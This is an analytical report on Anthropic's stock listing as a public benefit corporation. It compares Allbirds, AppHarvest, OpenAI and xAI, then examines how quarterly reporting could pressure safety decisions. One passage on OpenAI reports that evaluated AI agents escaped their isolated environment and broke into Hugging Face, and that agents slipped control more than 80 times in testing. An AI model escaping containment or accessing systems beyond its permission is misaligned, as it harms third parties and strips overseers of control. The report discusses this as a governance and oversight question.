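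Laureate's stated purpose probably would not have ruled out any sale of its universities. It did not specify a country, a number of students or a level of fees, so a company with universities in two countries could fulfil it as well as one with universities in 25. The board could therefore give shareholders what they wanted without having to argue that their interests outweighed the purpose. Anthropic's purpose of developing AI responsibly is about as broad.

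### Allbirds gives up its environmental purpose

Allbirds sold wool shoes to people who cared about the climate. It became a benefit corporation in 2016, with environmental conservation as its purpose, and listed in November 2021 at $15 a share. The price nearly doubled on the first day, valuing the company at about $4 billion. Then it opened too many shops and added products its customers did not want. Annual sales fell from about $298 million in 2022 to $190 million in 2024. These were ordinary retail mistakes that probably had little to do with the environmental purpose.

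In September 2025 Allbirds' board began looking for new money or a buyer. Its advisers and managers approached about 90 parties, and in March 2026 it agreed to sell the brand and the shoe business for $39 million to American Exchange Group, which manages fashion brands. That was roughly 1% of Allbirds' peak value, according to Fortune (2026). On 15 April, days before it was due to close, Allbirds announced that the listed company would carry on and buy AI computing equipment to rent out. Its shares rose 582% that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It* (2026).

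In Allbirds' proxy statement, *Notice of Special Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), the board asked shareholders to approve the sale of the shoe business and, in a separate proposal, to delete the environmental purpose and the benefit status from the charter. It explained that the new business "would be less focused on the public benefit of environmental conservation" and that it had also considered how the status might affect "financing flexibility and strategic alternatives". Neither proposal depended on the other, so shareholders could have approved the sale and kept the status. The board did not offer them a new public purpose better suited to computing.

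Allbirds had both of the protections that Dammann looked for. Dropping the status required two-thirds of all votes, and Class B shares, with ten votes each, carried about 80% of the total. Allbirds reported that on 3 June holders cast 26,898,660 votes for dropping the status and 28,038 against. Even if every Class A vote was in favour, at least four-fifths of the Class B votes must have been too. The sale of the shoe business received only 132 more votes than the proposal to drop the status, so hardly anyone seems to have treated the two proposals differently.

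Allbirds told shareholders in the same document that directors of a benefit corporation must balance all three interests in any sale. But the board described its review as "an effort to maximize stockholder value", and the reasons it gave concern price, cash, past losses and the chance of completing the deal, not the environment. In March, the board chose the written bid with the highest value after adjusting for the debts each bidder would take on.

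The directors may have discussed the environment without considering it important enough to list. They also had few options, because management doubted that the company could stay in business. The buyer intended to keep selling the shoes, and perhaps no available bid would have done more for the environment.

The turn to AI was more of a choice, because Allbirds could have paid its debts, given shareholders what was left and closed. Instead it decided to buy equipment that uses a great deal of electricity. By then the environmental purpose was only an obstacle for the directors to remove. The legal form did force them to admit that the new business was a poor fit and to hold a vote. An ordinary shoe company would not have had to do either to abandon its environmental promises. The vote took place less than two months after the announcement.

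Allbirds, now called Smartbird, appointed a new chief executive in June and doubled its borrowing facility to $100 million (Smartbird, 2026). Its shares were worth about $2.77 in late August, according to Stock Analysis' *Smartbird, Inc (BIRD)*. Because the company merged every twenty shares into one in 2024, that equals about 14 cents for each share that cost $15 in the IPO, before counting dividends. Smartbird's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) describes the company simply as "a Delaware corporation".

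Allbirds is the only company in the table known to have voted to give up benefit corporation status. The AI company xAI also dropped the status in 2024, while it was still private. Allbirds had already lost nearly all its value when it voted, so its decision isn't evidence of how shareholders would treat the purpose of a thriving company. It does show that shares with extra votes and a high voting threshold protect a company's purpose only from people who lack the votes to remove it.

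### AppHarvest's bankruptcy

AppHarvest grew tomatoes in very large greenhouses in eastern Kentucky, where much of the coal industry had disappeared, and its mission included creating good jobs there. It listed through a SPAC in early 2021, borrowed money to build more greenhouses, and filed for bankruptcy in July 2023. Creditors and other growers took over the greenhouses, and shareholders lost their investment.

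Bankruptcy law sets the order in which a failed company's creditors get paid, and a public purpose has no place in that order. Lenders gain influence well before bankruptcy, because a company running out of cash has to accept their terms. A benefit corporation's purpose is therefore much safer while the company has money. Anthropic faces little of this risk for now, though its commitments far exceed its cash.

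AppHarvest may have neglected its purpose before it ran out of money. Former workers told the news website Grist in 2023 that they endured dangerous heat in the greenhouses. They were among the people the company existed to help, but only stockholders could have sued over how it balanced that purpose against profit.

### Studies of benefit corporations

Dammann's study is the most relevant because it covers all 19 benefit corporations that traded publicly up to 2023. He had enough data to match 17 of them with 340 ordinary Delaware companies of similar size that had been listed for the same number of years. He reasoned that if benefit corporations were serious about their purposes, their charters should protect directors from shareholder pressure more than other charters do.

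In one study, benefit corporations' charters shielded their boards about as much as ordinary companies' charters did. The study scored each charter from zero to six for protective provisions, such as staggered terms for directors, and benefit corporations averaged 5.06 and ordinary companies 5.00. Their boards were also similar in size, age and education. Benefit corporations used multi-class shares somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

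Benefit corporations paid lower dividends than ordinary companies and had about half as much debt relative to their assets. Dammann suggests that they might be saving money for social goals, and that less debt gives managers more freedom to pursue them, but he calls any explanation conjecture. Profitability did not differ significantly. The average benefit corporation had an annual loss equal to 17% of its assets, compared with 12% for the average ordinary company. With only 17 companies, a study like this could detect only a very large difference in profits. Dammann also measured each company in its first year of trading as a benefit corporation, before any social purpose had much time to reduce its profits.

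Dammann also found that companies whose law firms had more experience with benefit corporations were more likely to write protections for their purpose into their charters. He concludes that weak charters may reflect inexperience, and advises lawmakers to wait before tightening the rules. He may be right, but another possible explanation is that the founders who cared most about their purpose chose lawyers who knew benefit corporations well.

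Research on investors has mostly dealt with private companies. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, studied all Delaware benefit corporations and found that they raised venture capital at twice the rate of ordinary corporations. Some of this reflected investors' own social aims. Investment rose when venture firms raised funds dedicated to social impact, and fell after states adopted policies against investing on environmental and social grounds. An earlier study by Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, which Dammann cites, looked at 295 benefit corporations that received investment between 2013 and 2019. They had raised more than $2.5 billion, some of it from mainstream venture firms.

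Benefit corporation status does not seem to deter private investors. But venture investors meet a company's founders before investing and can negotiate terms. Someone who buys listed shares through an index fund may not know that the company has a public purpose.

The evidence on reporting is older and less encouraging. J. Haskell Murray, a law professor, checked about a hundred early benefit corporations in 2015 and found that fewer than one in ten had published the report their states required. These were small private companies under state laws that differ from Delaware's. Listed companies have lawyers and investor relations staff to remind them to report, and Veeva, at least, does more than the minimum. However, how often a company reports is weak evidence of how honestly it judges itself.

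### The balancing duty in court

No widely known judgment has enforced the balancing duty against a listed company. In *Drakes Landing*, the July 2026 ruling on the sale of a benefit corporation, the company was a private lender, and its directors won. Investors sued Allbirds and AppHarvest after their shares fell, but they alleged that the companies had misled them about the business, a federal securities claim that any listed company can face.

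In February 2026 American Exchange Group offered about $19 million for the whole of Allbirds. At that price, the 2% stake needed to sue the directors for failing to balance the environment against shareholders' returns was worth about $380,000, which an environmental charity could have afforded. But the charity would have been suing to stop a sale that might have been other shareholders' last chance of a payment, and Allbirds had almost no money to spend on conservation.

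Dammann gives another reason such suits are rare. Shareholders often lose no money when directors neglect a public purpose, so there may be no damages to claim, and lawyers who work for a share of the damages have no reason to take the case. A charter could help by committing the company to pay the legal costs of shareholders who sue to defend the purpose, but none of the 19 charters did. The charters of all 17 benefit corporations in his matched sample protected directors from personal liability, as did those of the ordinary companies.

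### How far these companies resemble Anthropic

The companies in the table are far smaller than Anthropic. Veeva was worth somewhat less than $30 billion in April 2026, by the Henry Fund's figures, while Anthropic closed its first day at $1.75 trillion, about 60 times as much. Boardroom Alpha put Smartbird's market value at $28 million in August. Most of these companies also listed within a single year, just before the share prices of young companies collapsed, so it is hard to separate the effects of their legal form from those of bad timing.

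Few listed benefit corporations have faced an open conflict between purpose and profit, largely because they chose purposes that help sell their products. Vital Farms can charge more for eggs because its customers care how hens live. Warby Parker gives away glasses, which costs money but is also good advertising. Such purposes may do good, and a board has no reason to abandon them while they pay for themselves. Anthropic makes a similar argument when it says that customers want safe models. That argument would not help a board decide whether to withhold a model that customers were eager to buy.

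The consequences of failure are also much smaller for these companies than for Anthropic. If Warby Parker's directors neglected the company's purpose, fewer people would get free glasses, and another company or a charity could make up the difference. Anthropic's directors may have to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a serious attack while a competitor is about to release a similar one. None of the companies in the table has had to make a decision like that.

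## OpenAI and xAI: two other benefit corporations building AI

Two of Anthropic's competitors have also been benefit corporations. In October 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started as a benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up the status the next year without announcing it.

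### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit arm to raise money, but the non-profit's directors controlled that arm, and investors could not vote them out.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors exercised their legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and other investors were pressing for Altman's return. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

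The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI and found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. People often describe it instead as a fight between cautious directors and a chief executive in a hurry. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct had not obliged them to dismiss him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check the reasoning, and people still dispute what happened.

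OpenAI's directors could remove Altman but couldn't make anyone work for a successor. Many employees held stakes in the for-profit arm and were about to sell some of them at a high price. The directors also told staff very little about their reasons. A board that could point to a specific, documented danger might have kept more support, but this is untested.

### The restructuring of October 2025

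OpenAI then proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer oversee. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's oversight after Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed it to do so. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the revised plan in court.

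The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the equity, then worth $130 billion according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors own the rest.

The foundation's control comes from separate Class N shares, not from its 26% stake. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them, so it can replace the whole board, which Anthropic's trust cannot do. Anthropic also has shares called Class N, but they carry almost no votes.

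The public cannot enforce Anthropic's purpose in court, but OpenAI's foundation is a charity, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. Jennings's office identified the foundation's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

### What OpenAI promised California

OpenAI and the California Department of Justice signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) listing the commitments OpenAI made as a condition of Attorney General Rob Bonta not objecting to its restructuring. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings obtained mostly the same commitments.

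The most unusual commitment replaces the balancing duty on safety and security issues. On these, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. They therefore could not lawfully release a model they thought unsafe just to avoid a delay that would cost $5 billion.

Much depends on which decisions count as safety issues. Withholding a dangerous model clearly does, but the size of the next training run or the share of computing power for safety researchers could pass as a commercial matter. OpenAI has not published its interpretation, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the original restructuring.

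The memorandum also protects the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company develops and deploys models. The committee can order changes "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives what its directors receive.

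The committee has used this power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more data had held up other models and that the company had not pushed back. The public doesn't know which models these were or how long they were delayed.

The company also needs the foundation's written approval for several other decisions, including a change to the mission, a sale of the company and the creation of most new kinds of shares whose holders can vote for directors. It must publish a report on its mission every year, while Delaware law requires a report only every two years and only to stockholders.

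### What California can do if OpenAI breaks its promises

The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a weakening of its own Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to study the plan. The memorandum gives the state no veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to go to court within those 21 days.

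Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum sets no fines, but a judge could presumably order OpenAI to keep its promises. The attorney general kept all the state's other powers, including the power to supervise charities that hold assets in California.

The first serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The power to halt a release could not have stopped the agents, because they were running on experimental models inside the company. Oversight of development is also part of the committee's role, but OpenAI has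 not said whether anyone warned the committee's members beforehand.

On 16 November Bonta sued both the foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which can apply to any business. These laws allow the state to seek civil penalties, which the memorandum does not mention. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

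According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. Under the memorandum, senior company staff will be available to meet the office every quarter. If the complaint is accurate, the state did not get the information it wanted despite that access.

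### Two boards with nearly the same members

Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026. Most of the foundation's directors would therefore have to overrule or dismiss themselves to use its power over the company. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory", because no one had seen the non-profit impose its values on the business.

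The critics also point to directors' outside interests. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are OpenAI customers. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project has asked Bonta to examine whether the foundation is independent enough and to have its assets valued before OpenAI lists.

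OpenAI's defenders can reply that the attorneys general knew about the overlap and accepted most of it. They required only one more director besides Kolter to serve on the foundation's board and not the company's. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties.

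Some critics of the original plan saw real value in the settlement. Aprill considers it stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* is an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had fought the original plan. Its introduction describes the revised version as going "a fair way towards protecting the original mission". The Not For Private Gain report, which Whitmer later co-wrote, expresses more concern, but it rates 13 of 20 commitments as met or presumably met and three as potentially broken.

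The overlap should matter least on safety, where the law requires directors to put the mission first in both roles. It matters more when the foundation and the investors disagree, for instance over the price of a sale or the terms of a listing.

A lack of staff may be the bigger weakness on safety. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". A committee without full-time staff has to rely heavily on what the company tells it, and in July the company itself took about a week to realise that its agents were behind the attack.

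### OpenAI's delayed listing

In June 2026 Axios expected OpenAI to have published its prospectus by the time Anthropic sold its shares, but OpenAI moved more slowly. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September the company ruled out a 2026 listing, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) linked the decision to concern about the pace of AI development.

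Weak investor demand may also have played a part. In September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected, and it had not completed even the smaller round. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives these figures and says the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a little less definite on 8 December, calling 2027 "most likely" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*).

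A listing would dilute the foundation's 26% stake but would not by itself affect the Class N shares. These work rather like the Anthropic founders' special share, except that a charity holds them. But the memorandum's guarantee of control lasts only as long as the foundation keeps these shares, and its board may decide to give them up. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's powers, and the contract behind the safety committee's approval right, will remain in force after the listing.

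### How xAI dropped its benefit status

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation that would "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada's rules were stricter on paper than Delaware's. The Decoder reported that xAI would have to publish an outsider's assessment of its impact every year.

xAI ended the status on 9 May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI over that company's own mission. The change appeared in the records of Nevada's secretary of state, the source for MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, but xAI did not announce it. A year later Musk's own lawyer was still describing xAI in court filings as a benefit corporation. The public learned of the change in August 2025, when CNBC reported on filings that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the non-profit where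 Whitmer works, had found. According to a summary of that report on Dailymotion, xAI had never published an impact report, and the group accused it of having used the status for publicity.

xAI held the status for less than a year and a half, so few reports would have been due. There is also no clear sign that the company behaved differently afterwards. That helps its defence against the charge of abandoning its principles in 2024, but it also suggests that the status had not restrained xAI much in the first place.

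xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025 without taking the status up again. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business, and SpaceX listed in June. Its new shareholders bought into an AI developer with no legal duty to balance their interests against a public purpose. They do get the disclosures that any listed company must make. Had xAI been listed in 2024, it would have had to ask its shareholders openly to drop the status, as Allbirds did.

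### What a state official, a trust and nobody can stop

The table compares who outside management has a special right to intervene at each company.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that may be unsafe | The foundation's safety committee can halt it | The trust can advise, and its directors can seek a board vote | Nobody |
| Replacing directors | The foundation can replace them all | The trust can freely replace three of seven | Nobody beyond SpaceX's own board and stockholders |
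| Changing the public purpose | Needs the foundation's approval and 21 days' notice to California | The board must propose it, and the founders can carry the stockholder vote | xAI gave it up in 2024 |
| Risky tests inside the company | The safety committee can review them if it knows about them | The trust can ask for information | Nobody |

A state attorney general can sue any of the three under general law. California, for example, has been investigating xAI, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, even though xAI no longer claims a public purpose. Such laws can punish harm or deception, but they can't make a company put its mission ahead of profit when both choices are legal.

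OpenAI's promises give the state something more specific to enforce, and an attorney general can issue subpoenas and has no stake in the share price. But the state usually acts late. California sued nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and a court case can easily take longer than several generations of models. Attorneys general are also elected, and the next one may care less about AI. A trust or a safety committee can act privately before a release if it has the right powers and learns of the danger in time.

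The resistance an oversight body meets also depends on which power it uses. OpenAI's safety committee delayed two models without any pushback, by Kolter's account, but the board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023 set off a revolt. Delaying a product disrupts employees and investors much less than losing the chief executive. The Anthropic trust's main power, replacing some directors, is closer to removing a chief executive than to delaying a model.

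## Anthropic's first published quarter and the effects of quarterly reporting

Anthropic's new shareholders cannot outvote its founders, but they can sell their shares, and new results every three months will help them decide whether to do so. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the first full set, for July to September, to the prospectus on 2 November 2026, shortly before the listing.

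### The third-quarter results

The table compares the quarter with the previous one. Revenue and operating results come from Rijo, and costs and margins come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The second-quarter adjusted profit is an estimate based on the margin.

| US dollars, billions | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.56 | 16.96 |
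| Increase on the previous quarter | 6.8 (144%) | 5.4 (47%) |
| Operating expenses | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Operating profit or loss | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Adjusted operating profit | about 2.2 | 2.46 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's third-quarter growth of 47% would more than quadruple its revenue if sustained for a year, so it was slow only compared with the spring. Growth also slowed in dollars. Based on the first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion that Fortune (2026) reported in August, Anthropic added $6.8 billion to its quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced the third-quarter increase by about $600 million, and Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason.

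Operating profit is what remains after the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of the company's financing. Anthropic had made an operating profit only in the second quarter, after losing about $1.7 billion in the first. It attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

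Adjusted operating profit leaves out those donation charges and share-based pay. By this measure, Anthropic earned slightly more than in the second quarter, on much higher sales. Share-based pay still costs other shareholders, because it dilutes their stakes.

Most of the $23.3 billion net loss was non-cash. About $21.9 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss over nine months to such charges. The charges should disappear from the accounts once the notes convert to shares.

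Accounts of the quarter differed widely. AP called profit "still elusive", and Nolan emphasised slower growth and higher costs. Anthropic told investors on its IPO website that revenue was more than 12 times that of a year earlier. Mowshowitz, who had seen a preliminary figure of $16.8 billion, considered the company profitable but thought this was "not good growth". Prediction markets on Anthropic's value had fallen by only about 4% in response to that figure. Mowshowitz thought the fall was small because people already knew that Anthropic's models had struggled for a time against OpenAI's.

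Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and the October figures offer some support. October's annualised revenue of about $81 billion works out to roughly $6.8 billion a month, a fifth more than the third quarter's monthly average.

### Computing bills that do not depend on shareholders

Anthropic would need fast growth even without outside shareholders, because its purchase and lease commitments totaled $895.4 billion in the November filing. Its commitment to Google's cloud service alone had grown from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week since the first public filing.

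Anthropic has roughly $70 billion in payments due in the twelve months after September. That averages $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than its third-quarter revenue. The scheduled payments run to 2045, and Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that don't fix a dollar amount.

About $214 billion of the commitments belongs to arrangements that Anthropic can end or that start only if certain conditions are met. The remaining commitments total more than $680 billion. Some of the long contracts are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic must pay for capacity even if it does not use it.

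The long contracts are a sensible response to the third quarter, when short-term computing was so expensive, but they make it costlier to slow down. A company that rents computers for a few months can let the contracts lapse if it decides to hold back a model, whereas under a take-or-pay contract it keeps paying. It could use the spare capacity for safety research, which would be useful but would not bring in money to cover the payments.

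### How results could affect safety work without a vote

Stock analysts publish forecasts of a company's revenue and profit, and investors treat the average, or consensus, as a target. Shares often fall when a company misses it, even if its results are otherwise good. Anthropic had no established consensus for the third quarter because it was not yet listed. Its fourth-quarter results will be the first that investors can compare with a consensus. The annual report containing them is due by the end of March 2027, and the first quarterly report on Form 10-Q is due in May.

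A chief executive who cares about meeting analysts' consensus forecast has a reason to release a product before the quarter ends. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a safety team that wants more testing while the sales team wants the release and the finance chief sees a gap in the quarter's revenue. Sharma points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a model's risk assessment is adequate. Amodei would therefore take part in any decision to wait and then have to explain the missing revenue to analysts.

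The share price can also move a long way without any new results. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day and had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, though the two figures may not count shares in the same way. Such a fall doesn't affect the founders' votes, but their employees may find it harder to ignore.

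An employee's 10,000 shares were worth about $972,000 at the close on 19 November and $889,000 a day later. If the price stays low, Anthropic has to offer recruits more shares for the same pay, which dilutes existing shareholders, or lose some recruits to competitors. Managers who want to keep good researchers therefore have a reason to care about the price, whatever they think of investors. Employees who plan to donate their shares have a similar interest, because a higher price means more money for their cause. That interest could lead them to believe sincerely that an early release was good for the world.

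Anthropic now has more than 5,000 staff. Former employees and other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to maintain its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained "true to our vision" of putting safety and humans at the centre. The reported struggles began before the listing, so growth seems to be part of the cause, and public trading can at most have made them worse.

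A low share price also makes new capital more expensive. To raise $10 billion, Anthropic would have to sell about 120 million shares at the offer price of $83, but 200 million at $50. This matters little while the company has around $200 billion in cash and short-term investments, but it would matter more in a few years if revenue fell behind computing costs. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it spent billions.

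### What a one-month delay would cost

A rough calculation shows how large these pressures might be. It assumes that Anthropic had planned to release a major new model at the start of the third quarter, and that this model was responsible for half of the quarter's increase in revenue, or $2.7 billion. The half is a guess, since Anthropic does not publish revenue by model. The calculation also assumes that the money came in evenly over the three months, that a delay would have saved no costs, and that customers would not have made up the lost purchases before the quarter ended.

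| US dollars, billions | Actual third quarter | One-month delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.96 | 16.06 | 14.26 |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | 39% | 23% |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | +2.46 | +1.56 | −0.24 |
| Operating loss | 0.57 | 1.47 | 3.27 |

Delaying the model's release by a month would cost $0.9 billion, which is about 5% of the quarter's revenue but 37% of its adjusted operating profit. Profit falls by a larger percentage because the computing bills stay the same whether or not the model is on sale. If customers took up the model gradually, so that it earned three times as much in its third month as in its first, the delay would cost $1.35 billion.

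These figures may be too high, because Anthropic might be able to cancel some of its expensive short-term computing and many customers would still buy the model a month later. They may also be too low, because customers who pay by use can quickly move work to a competitor's newer model. According to EconoTimes, usage-based payments made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic could therefore lose sales for much longer than the month of delay.

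The missing $0.9 billion in revenue is tiny beside the company's $1.5 trillion value at its offer price, and should hardly matter to an investor who planned to hold the shares for ten years. But if the delay led investors to expect slower growth and the price fell by 5%, they would lose $75 billion on paper, more than 80 times the missing revenue. Quarterly results matter mainly because investors use them to guess how the company will do in later years, and they have few other figures for a company this young.

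Sharma recommends that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch, including its effects on cash, computing bills, forecasts and pay. On the assumptions above, Anthropic could easily afford the delay, losing $2.7 billion, or a little over 1% of its cash and short-term investments. The effects on forecasts and pay would be harder to manage, because growth would fall by half and thousands of employees would see the effect on their share price.

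### Evidence on reporting frequency

The best-known evidence that quarterly targets distort decisions comes from executives. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this meant a small sacrifice in value.

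Safety research looks vulnerable to cuts on this evidence. Under American accounting rules, companies deduct most research spending from profit immediately, while any benefit comes later and may be impossible to measure. But the executives were answering hypothetical questions, one of which specified a small sacrifice, so their answers are weak evidence of how much companies actually cut.

In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam (2018) studied actual investment. American companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports at different times between 1950 and 1970, so the economists could compare companies that had just begun to report more often with similar ones whose schedule had not changed. Companies that reported more often cut their annual investment in fixed assets by between 1% and 2% of total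 assets, a large effect. Their efficiency and sales growth later declined too, so they had probably cut useful investment as well as waste. In *Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation*, Renhui Fu and colleagues (2020) studied the same period and found that more frequent reporting also reduced companies' output of patented inventions.

A more recent test in Britain had a different result. Listed companies there had to publish quarterly statements from 2007 to 2014. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (2017), by Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Rajgopal, a researcher on the 2005 survey, found no significant effect on investment or research spending when the rule began. More analysts covered the companies, and more managers issued forecasts. By the end of 2015, fewer than one in ten companies had stopped quarterly reporting. Those that stopped did not invest more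 than the others, and they lost some of their analysts.

The two findings may both be right. Britain let companies issue a mostly narrative statement, which gives managers less reason to hit a number than a full set of accounts does. The American evidence covers stricter reporting, but it comes from a time when investors had far fewer other sources of information between reports. Anthropic's investors can follow app downloads, leaked revenue figures and prediction markets every day. An American company that reported less often today would probably escape less of the pressure than one that did so in 1960.

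### Evidence on going public

Research on the effects of listing as a whole also conflicts. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, by John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015), compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries between 2001 and 2011. The private companies invested about twice as much relative to their assets and responded more strongly to new opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as one would expect if earnings pressure caused it.

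However, they mainly measured physical investment, and private companies differ from listed ones in ways that size and industry do not capture. Naomi Feldman and colleagues (*Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms*, 2021) used tax returns and found nearly the opposite. Listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in research and development. Companies also put a larger share of their investment into research after going public. A listing may make it easier to finance projects that a bank would not lend against, and developing an AI model is an extreme example.

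In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared American companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003 and went public with those that filed but withdrew. The companies that withdrew might have been weaker to begin with, so Bernstein used Nasdaq movements in the two months after each filing to isolate the effect of going public. A falling market makes companies more likely to withdraw but has little to do with how inventive they are.

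Bernstein found that companies that went public produced about as many patents as they otherwise would have, but other inventors cited the new ones about 40% less. Some of the companies' best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less important work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring inventors and buying inventions from outside. This result does not depend on quarterly reports. Employees who can finally sell their shares may leave or lose interest even if the company never publishes a forecast, and Anthropic's staff have been able to sell some of theirs since the first day of trading.

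### How far this applies to a founder-controlled company

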